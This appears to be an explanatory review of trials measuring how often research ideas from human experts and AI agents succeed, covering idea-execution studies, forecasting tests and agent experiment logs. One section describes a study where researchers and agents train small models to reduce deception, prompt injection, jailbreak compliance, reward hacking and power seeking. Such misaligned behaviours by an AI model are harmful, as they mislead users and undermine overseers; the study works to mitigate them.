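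Some of the AI system's ideas were hard to carry out as written, but this explains little of the drop in their scores. Six of its 24 ideas called for human raters, such as native speakers of several languages, and participants switched to automatic scoring to save time and money. None of the human ideas needed that change. When Si and colleagues left out these six ideas, the AI scores still fell by 2.01 points. Another AI proposal named a dataset that does not exist. Participants spent more time on the human ideas, 113 hours compared with 94, which may have helped those ideas a little.

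The two human columns give the most useful comparison for the base rate of human failure. Reviewers expected an average effectiveness of 4.83 and found 4.78. Their expectations of human ideas were about right on average, but their early scores were a poor guide to which ideas would do well.

### Thirty ideas for making models behave

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI safety researchers for ways to correct alignment failures, which are bad behaviours such as lying under pressure. They collected 30 ideas from 28 people, who had worked in the field for 2.5 years on average and had each published on at least one of the failures. Researchers had up to eight hours per idea to specify what to train a small language model on and how. They could use AI assistants to help find papers and write the text, but the concept had to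 be their own.

Chen and colleagues then used each idea to train a model with three random seeds and scored the result. The researchers had no chance to see a score and revise their method.

The list of ideas was fixed before any results existed, but the ideas had already been screened. Researchers worked on whichever failure they felt most confident about fixing. A second expert then reviewed each proposal, and if the expert rejected it, Chen and colleagues gave the place to someone new. The 30 ideas are therefore closer to the hypothetical researcher's full projects in the first section than to the notes.

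For the AI side, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each alignment failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour, received its scores and tried again, and all five could read one another's results. The following table gives the percentage of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score that the best ideas closed:

| Alignment failure | Human ideas | Best human scores | Agents' best score | Methods the agents tried |
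|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 6 | 68% and 51% | 82% | 163 |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document) | 3 | 15% and 2% | 79% | 151 |
| Sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) | 4 | 12% | 26% | 221 |
| Jailbreaks (obeying harmful requests in disguise) | 7 | 10% | 67% | 152 |
| Power seeking | 1 | 23% | 41% | 162 |
| Reward hacking | 5 | 0% | 96% | 44 |
| Social bias | 4 | 0% | 60% | 170 |

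The human scores in the table do not reflect the official rule that a method scores zero if it fails to preserve the model's general abilities. The only idea for power seeking failed that check. In each of the first four rows, at least one human idea passed it and scored above zero.

So at least one human idea worked for four of the seven alignment failures, or 57%. With seven cases, the 95% interval runs from 18% to 90%. This is a rate per problem, and it overstates how often individual ideas work, because a problem with seven attempts counts as solved if even one of them has any effect.

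The results for each problem give only a range for how many individual ideas failed. At least four ideas succeeded, one for each of the first four problems. All ten ideas for the other three problems failed, so at most 20 of the 30 succeeded. The failure rate is therefore between 33% and 87%. It is probably in the upper part of that range, judging by the deception problem, where the human ideas did best. In its summary of the study, Anthropic gives an average of 20% for the six deception ideas. Two ideas at 68% and 51% would produce that average even if the other four had achieved nothing.

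### How one weak benchmark turns a gain into zero

For each alignment failure, Chen and colleagues used three to five benchmarks. On each one they calculated the share of the available improvement that a method achieved:

c = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The method's final score is the geometric mean of these shares, which for k benchmarks is

(c₁ × c₂ × … × cₖ)^(1/k)

Because the shares are multiplied, the official score is zero if the model fails to improve on any one benchmark. Suppose an untrained model scores 0.50 on each of three benchmarks, and a new method raises two of them to 0.80 but lowers the third to 0.49. An ordinary average of the three shares would be 39%, but the official score is zero. With 0.51 on the third benchmark, the official score would be 19%. On a test with 200 questions, about the average size here, the difference between 0.49 and 0.51 is four correct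 answers.

Small gains are therefore at the mercy of chance. On a 200-question test with scores around 50%, the choice of questions alone gives a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. A method that truly adds 3 points would show no gain on about one such test in five. If it had to show a gain on three independent tests, it would score zero about half the time, and with five tests about two thirds of the time. (This treats the untrained model's score as exact. The trained and untrained models answered the same questions, so some of the error cancels and the real risk is probably lower.)

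Chen and colleagues had good reason to require improvement on every benchmark, because a method can learn the quirks of one without improving the model's behaviour. When they let agents optimize for a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others. But the rule means that "scored zero" covers ideas that did nothing, ideas that did harm, and ideas that helped on most of the tests. The rule is lenient about size, since any improvement, even one as small as the 2% in the table, counts if it shows up on every benchmark.

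The check on general abilities was quite loose. Chen and colleagues tested knowledge, arithmetic and instruction following, and rejected a method only if a score clearly fell. With 200 to 300 questions per test, this meant a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points, so the human ideas that failed the check had probably done substantial damage. Several of the agents' winning methods nearly failed too. On problems including deception, jailbreaks and prompt injection, the winning method lowered the model's instruction-following score by 9.5 to 12 points. A stricter limit could have disqualified some of the agents' best results along with the human ones. Without the check, human ideas would have worked on five of the seven problems instead of four.

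### What eight hours without feedback leaves out

Researchers usually revise an idea when its results are disappointing, but the human participants in this trial could not. The scoring rule added to this disadvantage, because a human idea that improved only three of the four benchmarks scored zero and the trial was over. An agent with the same result could see its score on each benchmark and had up to two days to improve the one that fell short.

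The deception results suggest that much of the difference came from refining an idea rather than starting with a better one. According to Chen and colleagues, the best human idea and the agents' best method had the same core, which was to train the model to answer under pressure the way it answers a plain question, using its own honest answers as examples. The agents' version added pairs of examples that differed only in whether they contained a true or a false statement, so that the model would learn to correct falsehoods without contradicting everything it was told. AI judges also rated the winning methods for two other problems only slightly more original than the human ideas, at 39 against 36 out of 100 for sycophancy and 42 against 41 for power seeking.

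The proposal for that deception idea included instructions for two problems, because under the scoring rule an update that is too small scores zero "just like a broken one". If the model barely improved on a set of practice questions, training was to continue at a higher learning rate. If its general abilities suffered, the change was to be scaled back. The researcher had thus written some of the revisions in advance, but few people can foresee problems that well, and a plan can't cover the ones they miss.

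On some problems, the agents needed many attempts to beat the best human idea. On jailbreaks they took 14.5 hours, even though the best human idea had closed only 10% of the gap. They tried 152 methods on that problem in at most 48 hours, so at a steady pace they had made at least 45 attempts by then. On deception they took 9.7 hours. Anyone who had stopped the agents after one attempt on either problem would probably have concluded that the humans had better ideas.

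The ban on revision raised the human failure rate, but it can't account for all of the difference between the human and agent results. On the reward hacking problem, all five human ideas scored zero, while the agents had a method with a positive score within minutes of their first proposal, before they could have learned much from feedback. Either the agents' ideas were better suited to that problem from the start, or it helped that the agents wrote their own code, whereas Chen and colleagues received the human ideas as written descriptions.

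Chen and colleagues also started 30 new runs in which the agents received one human idea each, implemented it faithfully and then improved it, and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Both sets ended with similar scores, even though many of the human ideas had scored zero in their original form. The final scores are weak evidence that those ideas only needed revision, because the agents were allowed to abandon a human idea if something else worked better. In a separate test on jailbreaks, teams that started from five different human ideas explored more kinds of methods at first, but the extra variety was gone within about 20 attempts.

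Letting people revise their ideas makes a trial slower and smaller. In an earlier experiment on a different problem, two Anthropic researchers spent seven days improving four methods. This shows more fairly what a person can do with an idea, but four methods are too few to estimate a failure rate.

The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems. Chen and colleagues decline to call this a direct comparison, because the humans could not revise their ideas and because the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, which makes it too high. Anthropic's summary compares the 20% average for human ideas on deception with 85% for the agents, which is the average of their best results from several runs. That comparison is less careful, because an average result will nearly always be worse than a best result, whether the ideas came from humans or agents.

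The AI ideas did slightly worse than human ones in the Stanford trial and much better in the later one, but that doesn't show how much AI models' ideas improved in between. The later trial used a model two years newer and also let it learn from its results, while the Stanford model's ideas were one-shot, like the human ones. Neither trial separates the effects of these two changes.

### What 49 human ideas can establish

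The 19 human ideas from Stanford and the 30 from the alignment trial can't be added together, because "success" meant different things. The table gives the success rate under each standard, with the 95% interval that a sample of that size allows:

| Standard | Human ideas that met it | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, good enough for a conference (estimate) | about 2 of 19 | 11% | 1% to 33% |
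| Stanford, good enough for a conference (upper limit) | 9 of 19 | 47% | 24% to 71% |
| Stanford, noticeable improvement on existing methods (estimate) | about 5 of 19 | 26% | 9% to 51% |
| Alignment trial, gain on every benchmark (lower limit) | 4 of 30 | 13% | 4% to 31% |
| Alignment trial, gain on every benchmark (upper limit) | 20 of 30 | 67% | 47% to 83% |

The intervals cover only sampling error, calculated as if the ideas were a random sample of what such researchers produce. They don't account for people quitting or an expert rejecting some proposals, both of which make human ideas look better than they are. The intervals also leave out the possibility that researchers kept good ideas for themselves, which would make human ideas look worse.

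The trials still narrow the range of plausible success rates a little. Noam Shazeer's guess that an idea has a 2% chance of working looks too pessimistic for ideas like these, if working means beating a baseline. At that rate, the chance of four or more successes in 30 attempts is about 0.3%. Shazeer probably had a higher standard and a much more optimized baseline in mind. The Stanford results also count strongly against expecting most ideas to be publishable after a single attempt.

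Neither trial covers the research that matters most to large AI companies, such as ideas that need new architectures, large datasets or months of computing. The Stanford ideas involved no training, and the alignment ideas were limited to about half an hour of training on a model of 2 to 7 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues also say that researchers at the leading laboratories might have had better ideas with more time and stronger incentives.

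A larger trial would help. Measuring a success rate of about 10% to within 5 percentage points either way takes roughly 138 ideas. At the Stanford trial's average cost of $2,850 per project, that would be about $390,000 plus computing, and nearly all of the money would pay people to carry out the ideas. In the alignment trial, an idea cost at most $1,200, for eight hours of an expert's time at $150 an hour. Si and colleagues hoped in 2025 that coding agents would eventually take over the implementation, and agents did implement the ideas in the 30 runs that began from a human idea.

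## How well experts predict which ideas will work

A researcher whose ideas mostly fail may be a poor judge of ideas, or a good judge in a field where few ideas work. Suppose that 10 of a researcher's 100 ideas would work, and that the researcher pursues 8 of those 10 and 27 of the other 90. Of the 35 ideas pursued, 8 work, or 23%. A colleague who picks ideas at random in a newer area where 23% of them work would have the same success rate on average.

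A prediction test can tell these two researchers apart. Everyone judges the same ideas before seeing any results, so the scores don't depend on who had better ideas or worked harder on them.

### Twenty-five experts and 45 pairs

The main test of human experts is in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, by Wen and colleagues (a different Wen from the one who compared optimizers). They took pairs of ideas from papers at leading conferences, such as two methods for getting a language model to ignore its safety training. Each pair came from a single paper that had compared the two ideas on at least three benchmarks, and the winner was the idea that did better on most of them. A language model described the ideas without giving their results, and students checked the 1,585 test pairs against the papers.

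For the human comparison, Wen and colleagues used 45 pairs of ideas from five topics in natural language processing and recruited five researchers for each topic. These 25 experts had written an average of 19 papers, and about two thirds had published on their assigned topic. They picked a winner for each pair in their topic and explained their choice, taking 9.1 minutes on average. Wen and colleagues dropped three of the 225 answers because the expert had already read about both ideas.

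They also trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on the results of 6,000 older pairs of ideas, and let it search papers published before June 2024. At least one idea in every test pair came out after that date.

| Who predicted | Pairs | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experts | 45 | 48.9% |
| Best expert in each topic, chosen afterwards | 45 | 60.0% |
| Trained model | 45 | 64.4% |
| Trained model, full test set | 1,585 | 77.0% |
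| Trained model, unpublished ideas | 33 | 63.6% |

Wen and colleagues picked the top scorer in each topic after seeing the scores, so the best experts' 60% is not evidence of skill. If all five experts in a topic had guessed at random on nine pairs, the best of them would have got 69% right on average.

### What 22 right answers can rule out

The majority vote was right on 22 of the 45 pairs. The usual approximation for a 95% confidence interval is

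0.489 ± 1.96 × √(0.489 × 0.511 / 45)

which runs from 34% to 63%, and an exact calculation gives 34% to 64%. The result therefore fits experts who were guessing. But it also fits a majority vote that is right 60% of the time, which would score 22 or lower in about one test out of 11.

The test rules out the possibility that each expert was right 65% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, because the majority would then have been right 76% of the time, well above the interval. But the experts may have made the same mistakes, and voting helps much less when that happens. They often picked the more mathematically complex idea in pairs where it had lost.

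The experts didn't agree much, either. Their individual answers matched the majority 75.1% of the time, but each expert's own vote counted toward that majority, so even five people answering by coin toss would match their own majority 69% of the time.

The model's lead over the experts is also uncertain. It got 29 of the 45 pairs right, and the experts got 22. If its mistakes were independent of theirs, there would be about 15 pairs that only the model got right and about 8 that only the experts got right. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven 21% of the time. The 45 pairs were probably harder than average, since a model with 77% accuracy would get 29 or fewer right on 45 typical pairs only about 4% of the time.

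However, the model faced a stricter test than the experts. It saw each pair twice, with the order of the ideas swapped, and got credit only if it picked the winner both times. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) scores models the same way and notes that random answers would earn 25% under this rule, not 50%. Wen and colleagues wrote that untrained models did no better than random guessing, but GPT-4.1 scored about 51% before its training. It may have had some real ability but lost credit whenever swapping the ideas changed its answer.

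### Ideas that had already reached a paper

Even if the experts had no skill on these pairs, they could still be good at choosing research projects. Researchers use much of their judgment to rule out ideas that are obviously flawed, too expensive or already known to fail. Wen and colleagues' pairs contained hardly any such ideas, because somebody had thought both ideas in each pair worth including in a paper.

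Statisticians call this restriction of range. For the same reason, height predicts success at basketball much better among all adults than among professional players, who are nearly all tall. Let r be the correlation between an expert's judgments and the outcomes across all ideas, and let u be the spread of outcomes among published ideas divided by the spread among all ideas. Among the published ideas, the correlation falls to

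r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If judgments and outcomes both follow bell curves, an expert picks the better of two ideas with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r′)/π. An expert with a correlation of 0.6 across all ideas (an invented figure) would do roughly this well:

| Spread of outcomes compared with all ideas | Correlation | Pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.60 | 70% |
| Half | 0.35 | 61% |
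| A quarter | 0.18 | 56% |

Nobody has measured u for machine learning. But a test with 45 pairs could easily fail to detect the skill of an expert in either of the last two rows, even though that expert would be very useful to a laboratory choosing among raw ideas.

Restriction of range can't fully explain the experts' results, because the trained model judged the same kind of pairs and got 77% right on the full set. The descriptions must therefore contain useful information that the experts missed. Some of it may concern how papers report results rather than which ideas are better. The correct answer for each pair was whatever the paper had reported, even if the researchers had tuned the older method badly. An expert who rightly believed that the older method would win a fair comparison was therefore marked wrong. A model trained on 6,000 published results could learn which kinds of method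 papers usually report as better.

Wen and colleagues looked for such shortcuts by having a language model suggest features that might influence the trained model, then testing 289 of them. The trained model somewhat favoured ideas designed for a specific field or task. It was right on 81% of pairs when the more specialized idea had won, but on only 62% when that idea had lost. Since 62% is still better than chance, this shortcut can't account for all of the model's success.

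The 33 unpublished pairs are a better check because their results did not come from published papers. Each pair compared a new idea, carried out in the Stanford trial, with its baseline. The model got 21 right, or 63.6%, with a 95% interval from 45% to 80%. That accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the new ideas beat their baselines. If 21 of the 33 new ideas had lost, always picking the baseline would have been just as accurate.

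### Nine minutes and no pilot

Researchers can usually run a pilot before choosing between two ideas, and a study of AI agents at Meta shows how much that can help. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,000 pairs of programs that agents had written for machine-learning tasks, leaving out near-ties, and tested whether models could predict which program in each pair would lead to the better final result. Three models that could only read the plans, the code and earlier results were right 65% to 67% of the time. One of them, GPT-5, was right 78.5% of the time when it could also run small experiments for five minutes, 82.8% with half an hour, and 84.0% with four hours.

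Most of the improvement came from the first five minutes. Foster and colleagues did not test any people, but if pilot experiments help people as much as they helped GPT-5, experts who predict very poorly from written descriptions could be quite good at choosing projects in practice.

Experience with a particular setup may matter even more. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gathered 2,653 real experiments from nine research setups and had Claude Opus 5 predict how much each change would help. They scored the predictions by rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ordering and 0 for one unrelated to the results. Across five setups, the correlation rose from 0.51 to 0.77 when the model could read records of earlier experiments in the same setup. In one of them, raising the model's reasoning effort from lowest to highest improved the correlation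 only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding the records at the lowest effort raised it to 0.89.

One of their cases shows why knowing the specific setup matters. They tested a variant of the Muon optimizer in Nanochat, a small open-source training project. A simple statistical method predicted an improvement because similar changes had helped in other setups. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the variant made its results worse. Wen and colleagues' experts had to judge ideas in other people's setups, without the records a researcher builds up over months on one project.

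Experiments are also imperfect guides to which ideas will work. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had models compare 18,438 pairs of programs written by agents. Given the code and a report on the data, the better of two models picked the winner 61.5% of the time. Running both programs and choosing the one with the higher validation score (its score on practice data) was right only 72.2% of the time, because the ranking often changed on the final test data. The model's improvement over random guessing was about half that of running the programs.

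### Committees that disagree about finished papers

Experts also disagree about research after the results are in, as the two NeurIPS experiments mentioned in the first section show. In 2014, the programme chairs had two committees review about 170 of the 1,678 submissions, as they describe in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The chairs of the 2021 conference repeated the experiment on a larger scale, and Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, report both sets of results:

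| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two decisions | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |

The third row depends on the acceptance rate. If two committees each accept a random 22.7% of papers, as in 2021, they disagree on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 35.1% of them. The real committees disagreed less often, but not by a wide margin. Predicting that the second committee would make the same decisions as the first would have been right for 77.0% of papers, slightly less often than predicting that it would reject every paper (77.3%).

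One committee's decision still helped predict the other's. If one committee accepted a paper, the other had a 49% chance of accepting it too, compared with 15% if the first had rejected it. The committees agreed least about which papers were best. They picked 29 and 25 papers for special presentations, and only 3 were on both lists.

These committees had already seen the results of the experiments, so they disagreed about the value of the work rather than how the experiments would turn out. Even a researcher who could predict every benchmark score would therefore often be wrong about which projects a conference would accept. Wen and colleagues avoided this problem by defining success as winning on benchmarks.

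In a survey of authors at the 2021 conference, the typical author put a paper's chance of acceptance at about 70%, when the real rate was about 26%. But when an author had one paper accepted and another rejected, the author had ranked the accepted one higher about two thirds of the time. Authors were far too optimistic about their own papers but had some ability to tell which were better, and a hit rate alone doesn't separate the two. A researcher like this will start too many projects but still do better than chance at choosing which to start first.

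### People and models in 2026

Newer tests suggest that experts have some ability to predict research. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) compares people with GPT-4o on 100 AI-related advances, giving both the same background evidence. People were right on 73.0% of yes-or-no questions, against 52.5% for the model, and on 67.0% of multiple-choice questions, against 40.0%. The advances had already happened, so participants skipped any they recognized, though some may have half-remembered others. The questions were about whether and when an advance would come, not which of two methods would perform better. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

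*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Experts answered about 20% correctly, and AI models answered between 14% and 26% correctly. Many questions required a number or a written explanation, so guessing would score below 50%. The experts also rated how predictable each result was without running the experiment. They were right on about 5% of the results they rated least predictable and about 80% of those they rated most predictable. The models gave ratings too, but their accuracy stayed near 20% whatever the rating.

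Even a researcher whose predictions are usually wrong benefits from knowing which results are predictable, because they can skip those experiments and spend the money on others. The models that Sehwag and colleagues tested, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are about a year old, and newer ones may do better. Zheng and colleagues found that their model was more accurate when it was more confident, so a model's confidence can sometimes indicate whether its prediction is likely to be right.

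Current models do fairly well at predicting the results of small machine-learning experiments. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026), models proposed 288 changes to programs for eight old competition tasks, and 269 gave usable results. Five models then predicted the new score from the code and a description of the change. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, correctly predicting whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the changes. Its predictions had an R² of 0.49, so they captured about half of the variation in the results. If predictions and results follow bell curves, picking the model's top-ranked change gives on average √0.49, or 70%, of the gain from picking the best one.

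The 82% is not comparable with the experts' 48.9%. Half of the changes in Bansal and colleagues' set were meant to make the score worse, so the set varied more widely in quality than Wen and colleagues' pairs. The models also saw the exact code. But each change ran only once, so random variation in training probably lowered the models' measured accuracy.

Training a model on past results can improve its predictions, but the benefit may shrink in a new field. Mule and colleagues trained a small, 8-billion-parameter model on pairs of ideas from language benchmarks. It picked the better idea in 77.1% of new pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. On benchmarks from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, the same model scored 45.7% and GPT-5 scored 46.0%, though this set included pairs with close results, which the first set left out.

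None of these 2026 studies of machine-learning experiments had human experts make the same predictions as the models, and neither did Jaffe and Sherburn when they tested how well models predict experiment scores. Zheng and colleagues describe one case in which people wrongly preferred a complicated neural network to a simpler method, but one case isn't enough to estimate how accurate people are. The direct comparison between experts and models on competing research ideas is therefore still limited to 45 pairs and a model from 2025.

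A better test would include both good and bad ideas and give people and models the same pilot results. It would need about 194 pairs of ideas to have an 80% chance of distinguishing experts who are right 60% of the time from people who are guessing. If five experts judged each pair, at nine minutes per answer, they would need about 147 hours in total, less time than participants in the Stanford trial spent carrying out two ideas. Reading the pilot results would take extra time, but the outcomes could come from experiments that laboratories are already running.

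## How often AI agents' own ideas fail

The software that runs an AI agent's experiments usually records every one, including the failures that people seldom write down. These logs provide a count of attempts, which human research mostly lacks. But many entries are small changes to a setting, which few researchers would call ideas, and many successes are based on a single score.

### Agents that search for a better score

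The best-known log comes from autoresearch, a program that Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026. An agent edits the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the edit only if the model predicts unseen text better than before. It tries about 12 edits an hour. *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* (Tan) reports how many edits the agent tried and kept in two of Karpathy's runs, and *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (Kahn, 2026) reports the same for a two-day run.

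*AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) replaced the single agent with self-organizing teams. A summary by Scripps AI Enablement compares the two systems when both start from the same training program, which an earlier search had already improved.

Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepScientist*, built a system that screens its ideas before testing them. It starts from a published method and proposes ways to beat it. A language model then gives each idea three scores from 0 to 100, for usefulness (u), quality (q) and the value of exploring something new (e), and the system tests the idea with the highest value of

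w₁u + w₂q + κe

where w₁ and w₂ are fixed weights and a larger κ favours unexplored ideas. Gemini 2.5 Pro ran the main process and Claude Opus 4 wrote the code, while three human experts checked the output for made-up results.

*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) describes Jr. AI Scientist, a system modelled on a student's first project. It also starts from one published paper and its code. OpenAI's o4-mini proposed the ideas and Claude Sonnet 4 implemented them. The system had 12 rounds to get an idea running and up to 50 more to revise it until it beat the paper's method.

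| Agents and date | Attempts counted | What counts as a success | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch, one chip (March 2026) | 83 experiments | Any better score | 15 | 18% |
| Autoresearch, eight chips (March 2026) | 276 experiments | Any better score | 29 | 10.5% |
| Autoresearch, two days (March 2026) | about 700 experiments | An improvement in training | 20 | 2.9% |
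| Autoresearch, improved start (2026) | 100 experiments | Any better score | 0 | 0% |
| AutoScientists, same improved start (2026) | 93 experiments | Any better score | 7 | 7.5% |
| DeepScientist (September 2025) | about 5,000 ideas proposed | An advance on the published method | 21 | 0.4% |
| DeepScientist (September 2025) | about 1,100 ideas tested | An advance on the published method | 21 | 1.9% |
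| Jr. AI Scientist (2025) | about 10 ideas per paper | Beating the published method | 1 | 10% |

DeepScientist left about 3,900 of its 5,000 ideas untested, so its 0.4% doesn't measure failure in the sense used here. The better figure is the 1.9% of tested ideas that were advances. The untested ideas would contain about 74 more advances if they were as good as the tested ones, and fewer if the screening favored better ideas.

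DeepScientist's 21 advances vary a lot in size. Its method for identifying which agent caused a team of agents to fail raised accuracy from 16.67% to 47.46% in one setting. Its method for making language models generate text faster raised the speed from 190.25 to 193.90 tokens per second, a gain of 1.9%. For detecting text written by AI, the system produced three methods in two weeks, each an improvement on the last. If all three are among the 21 advances, fewer than 21 separate ideas worked.

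Jr. AI Scientist had the most lenient test. It could revise an idea up to 50 times and stop as soon as one version improved the results. If every version of a useless idea had an independent 5% chance of passing, 92% of useless ideas would eventually pass. Only about one in ten ideas worked, which suggests either that most of the others made results clearly worse or that the human reviewers, who removed some ideas, caught those that had passed by chance.

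*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* reports on an even smaller sample of four research ideas, attempted by agents that used Gemini 2.5 Pro and the coding agent Claude Code. Three of the four failed, which gives a 95% interval for the success rate of about 1% to 81%.

Autoresearch's success rate fell from 18% to zero as its starting point became better optimized, much as success rates are lower at Bing than in the rest of Microsoft. The runs also differed in other ways, so this pattern is only suggestive. But AutoScientists found seven improvements starting from the point where autoresearch found none, so there were probably still improvements to find.

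Most of these systems used models that newer ones have since replaced. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, argue that a limitation measured in one model is evidence only about that model on the date it was tested. That applies to these results too, but a better model wouldn't necessarily succeed more often. It might attempt harder things, as the OpenAI models in Kanke's study seemed to do when they set themselves stricter tests.

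### How many successes luck can produce

Autoresearch keeps a change if its score beats the best one so far. Suppose that none of the changes had any effect and the scores differed only by chance. The first change would beat the baseline half the time. The second would have to beat both earlier scores, which would happen a third of the time, and the third would have to beat three. Over n changes, the expected number that the agent keeps is

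1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n + 1)

By this estimate, luck alone would account for 4.0 kept changes out of 83 tried, 5.2 out of 276 and 6.1 out of 700. The agent kept 15, 29 and 20, so luck can't explain most of its successes, but it could explain up to about a quarter of them in the shortest run and nearly a third in the longest. The real number of flukes is probably lower, because many changes make a model clearly worse and have little chance of a winning score.

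The same reasoning makes autoresearch's zero out of 100 weaker evidence against its ideas. When a program has won a search, some of its score is probably due to luck, which makes it harder to beat. If it were the luckiest of 100 equally good versions, there would be a 50% chance that none of the next 100 equally good versions scored higher.

Karpathy tested the improvements from the two-day run on a larger model, where the 20 changes together made training 11% faster, cutting the time from 2.02 to 1.80 hours according to @adlrocha's *Auto-research*. This is good evidence that the changes helped as a group, since a lucky score on the small model would not speed up a different one. It doesn't show that all 20 helped. If they contributed equally, each cut the time by about 0.6%, but a few large gains and a dozen useless changes could produce the same total.

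Judging by the dates, the run of 276 experiments may have been the start of the two-day run. If so, at least 9 of the 29 changes the agent had kept by then were not among the final 20.

Agents can even keep changes that do harm. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how the AI company let agents compete for two weeks in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The agents could change the optimizer and a few related settings. They tended to add components and rarely tried removing any, so the company had them remove each component in turn and train again. For one recipe, removing the harmful components and readjusting some settings saved about 20 steps, a third of the 60 steps by which the best agent eventually beat the human record.

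The contest guards against lucky seeds by requiring results to clear a noise floor. One agent's recipe for reaching the target in 2,950 steps was backed by 31 runs, and another agent's equally fast recipe was backed by 8. Logs of single runs, like autoresearch's, would need similar repetition before the number of kept changes could be treated as the number of real improvements.

Luck also affects which logs become public. Kahn reports that Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, left autoresearch running overnight and announced a 19% gain after 37 experiments. Someone whose agent found nothing overnight had less reason to announce it. Even if a log records every failure, the logs that people hear about are selected for success, much as published papers are. Kirgis and colleagues similarly point out that a developer can submit many AI-written papers and mention only those that a conference accepts.

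### Settings, borrowed methods and new ideas

Most of the changes autoresearch kept in the run of 83 experiments were new values for existing settings. According to Tan's list, the agent halved the amount of text processed per update, raised two learning rates, and made the model one layer deeper. It also reduced the amount of preceding text that some layers could use from half of the passage to a quarter, and then to an eighth. These two reductions count as two successes, though a researcher would probably describe them as one idea and its adjustment. The list also starts with the unchanged baseline, so there may be 14 improvements rather than 15.

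Critics told Karpathy that this was little more than AutoML, a family of older methods that automatically search for good settings and model designs. He replied that the older methods were far weaker, because his agent could write any code, learn from earlier experiments and look things up on the internet. Those abilities are a real difference, but the changes the agent kept look much like the results of a search over settings. Its success rate is therefore weak evidence of how often an agent's more original ideas work.

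Prime Intellect tested the originality of agents' ideas directly. In the main runs, agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 made about 10,000 training runs and used about 14,000 chip-hours. Both beat the best human entry, which reached the target in 2,990 steps. The Claude agent needed 2,930 steps and the OpenAI agent needed 2,950. But both relied heavily on combining and tuning methods that human competitors had posted. In a separate run, every idea had to pass a novelty check, and none improved on the baseline.

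A success rate of zero probably understates how good those ideas were. The company noticed that when the agents tried a new optimizer, they often adjusted its special settings before retuning the learning rate, and so gave up on promising methods too early. One agent also stopped some runs before the learning rate had finished falling, though much of the improvement in loss tends to appear as it falls. The company gives Soap, one of the optimizers that did well in NVIDIA's large tests, as an example of a method dropped too soon. The agents abandoned it and the related Shampoo in their first run, so a tally made then would have counted Soap as a failure, but both agents later beat the human record with recipes that include a form of Soap.

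### Thousands of ideas carried out automatically

The three researchers who ran the Stanford trial later replaced its human participants with software. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes their system, which turns a written idea into code, runs the experiment and returns the score. They gave it two problems: training a small language model to the lowest possible loss in 25 minutes, and improving GRPO, DeepSeek's reinforcement learning algorithm, for teaching a small model mathematics.

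They first asked three models for 50 ideas each, and had each model write the code for its own. On the first problem, more than 90% of the ideas from Claude Opus 4.5 ran, as did 90% of those from Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the mathematics problem, 84% of Sonnet's ideas ran, but only 42% ran when GPT-5 wrote the code for the same ideas. Changing the model that wrote the code therefore halved the share that ran, for reasons unrelated to the quality of the ideas.

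The models then improved their ideas through evolutionary search. In each of ten rounds, a model saw earlier ideas with their scores, and proposed both variations on the successful ones and completely new ones. Each model produced 500 ideas for the mathematics problem and 800 for the other. An AI judge sorted these into changes to existing settings and new algorithms, meaning anything that required new code:

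| Problem and baseline | Average for settings | Average for new algorithms | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 48.0% accuracy (higher is better) | 44.4% to 48.4% | 44.5% to 46.5% | 69.4% |
| Language model, loss of 3.255 (lower is better) | 3.251 to 3.329 | 3.419 to 3.894 | 3.141 |

The ranges cover the three models. For every model on both problems, the average new algorithm did worse than the baseline, even though the model had seen earlier results before proposing most of these ideas. We can't tell from the averages what share of the ideas failed, because a few very bad results can lower an average a lot, and probably did on the language-model problem. The averages do rule out a typical result comfortably above the baseline.

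Changes to settings failed less often than new algorithms, but new algorithms gave the best result in four of the six combinations of model and problem. Settings changes gave the best result in one, and the two approaches tied in the other. An agent that changed only settings would probably fail less often, but in most cases it would miss its best result.

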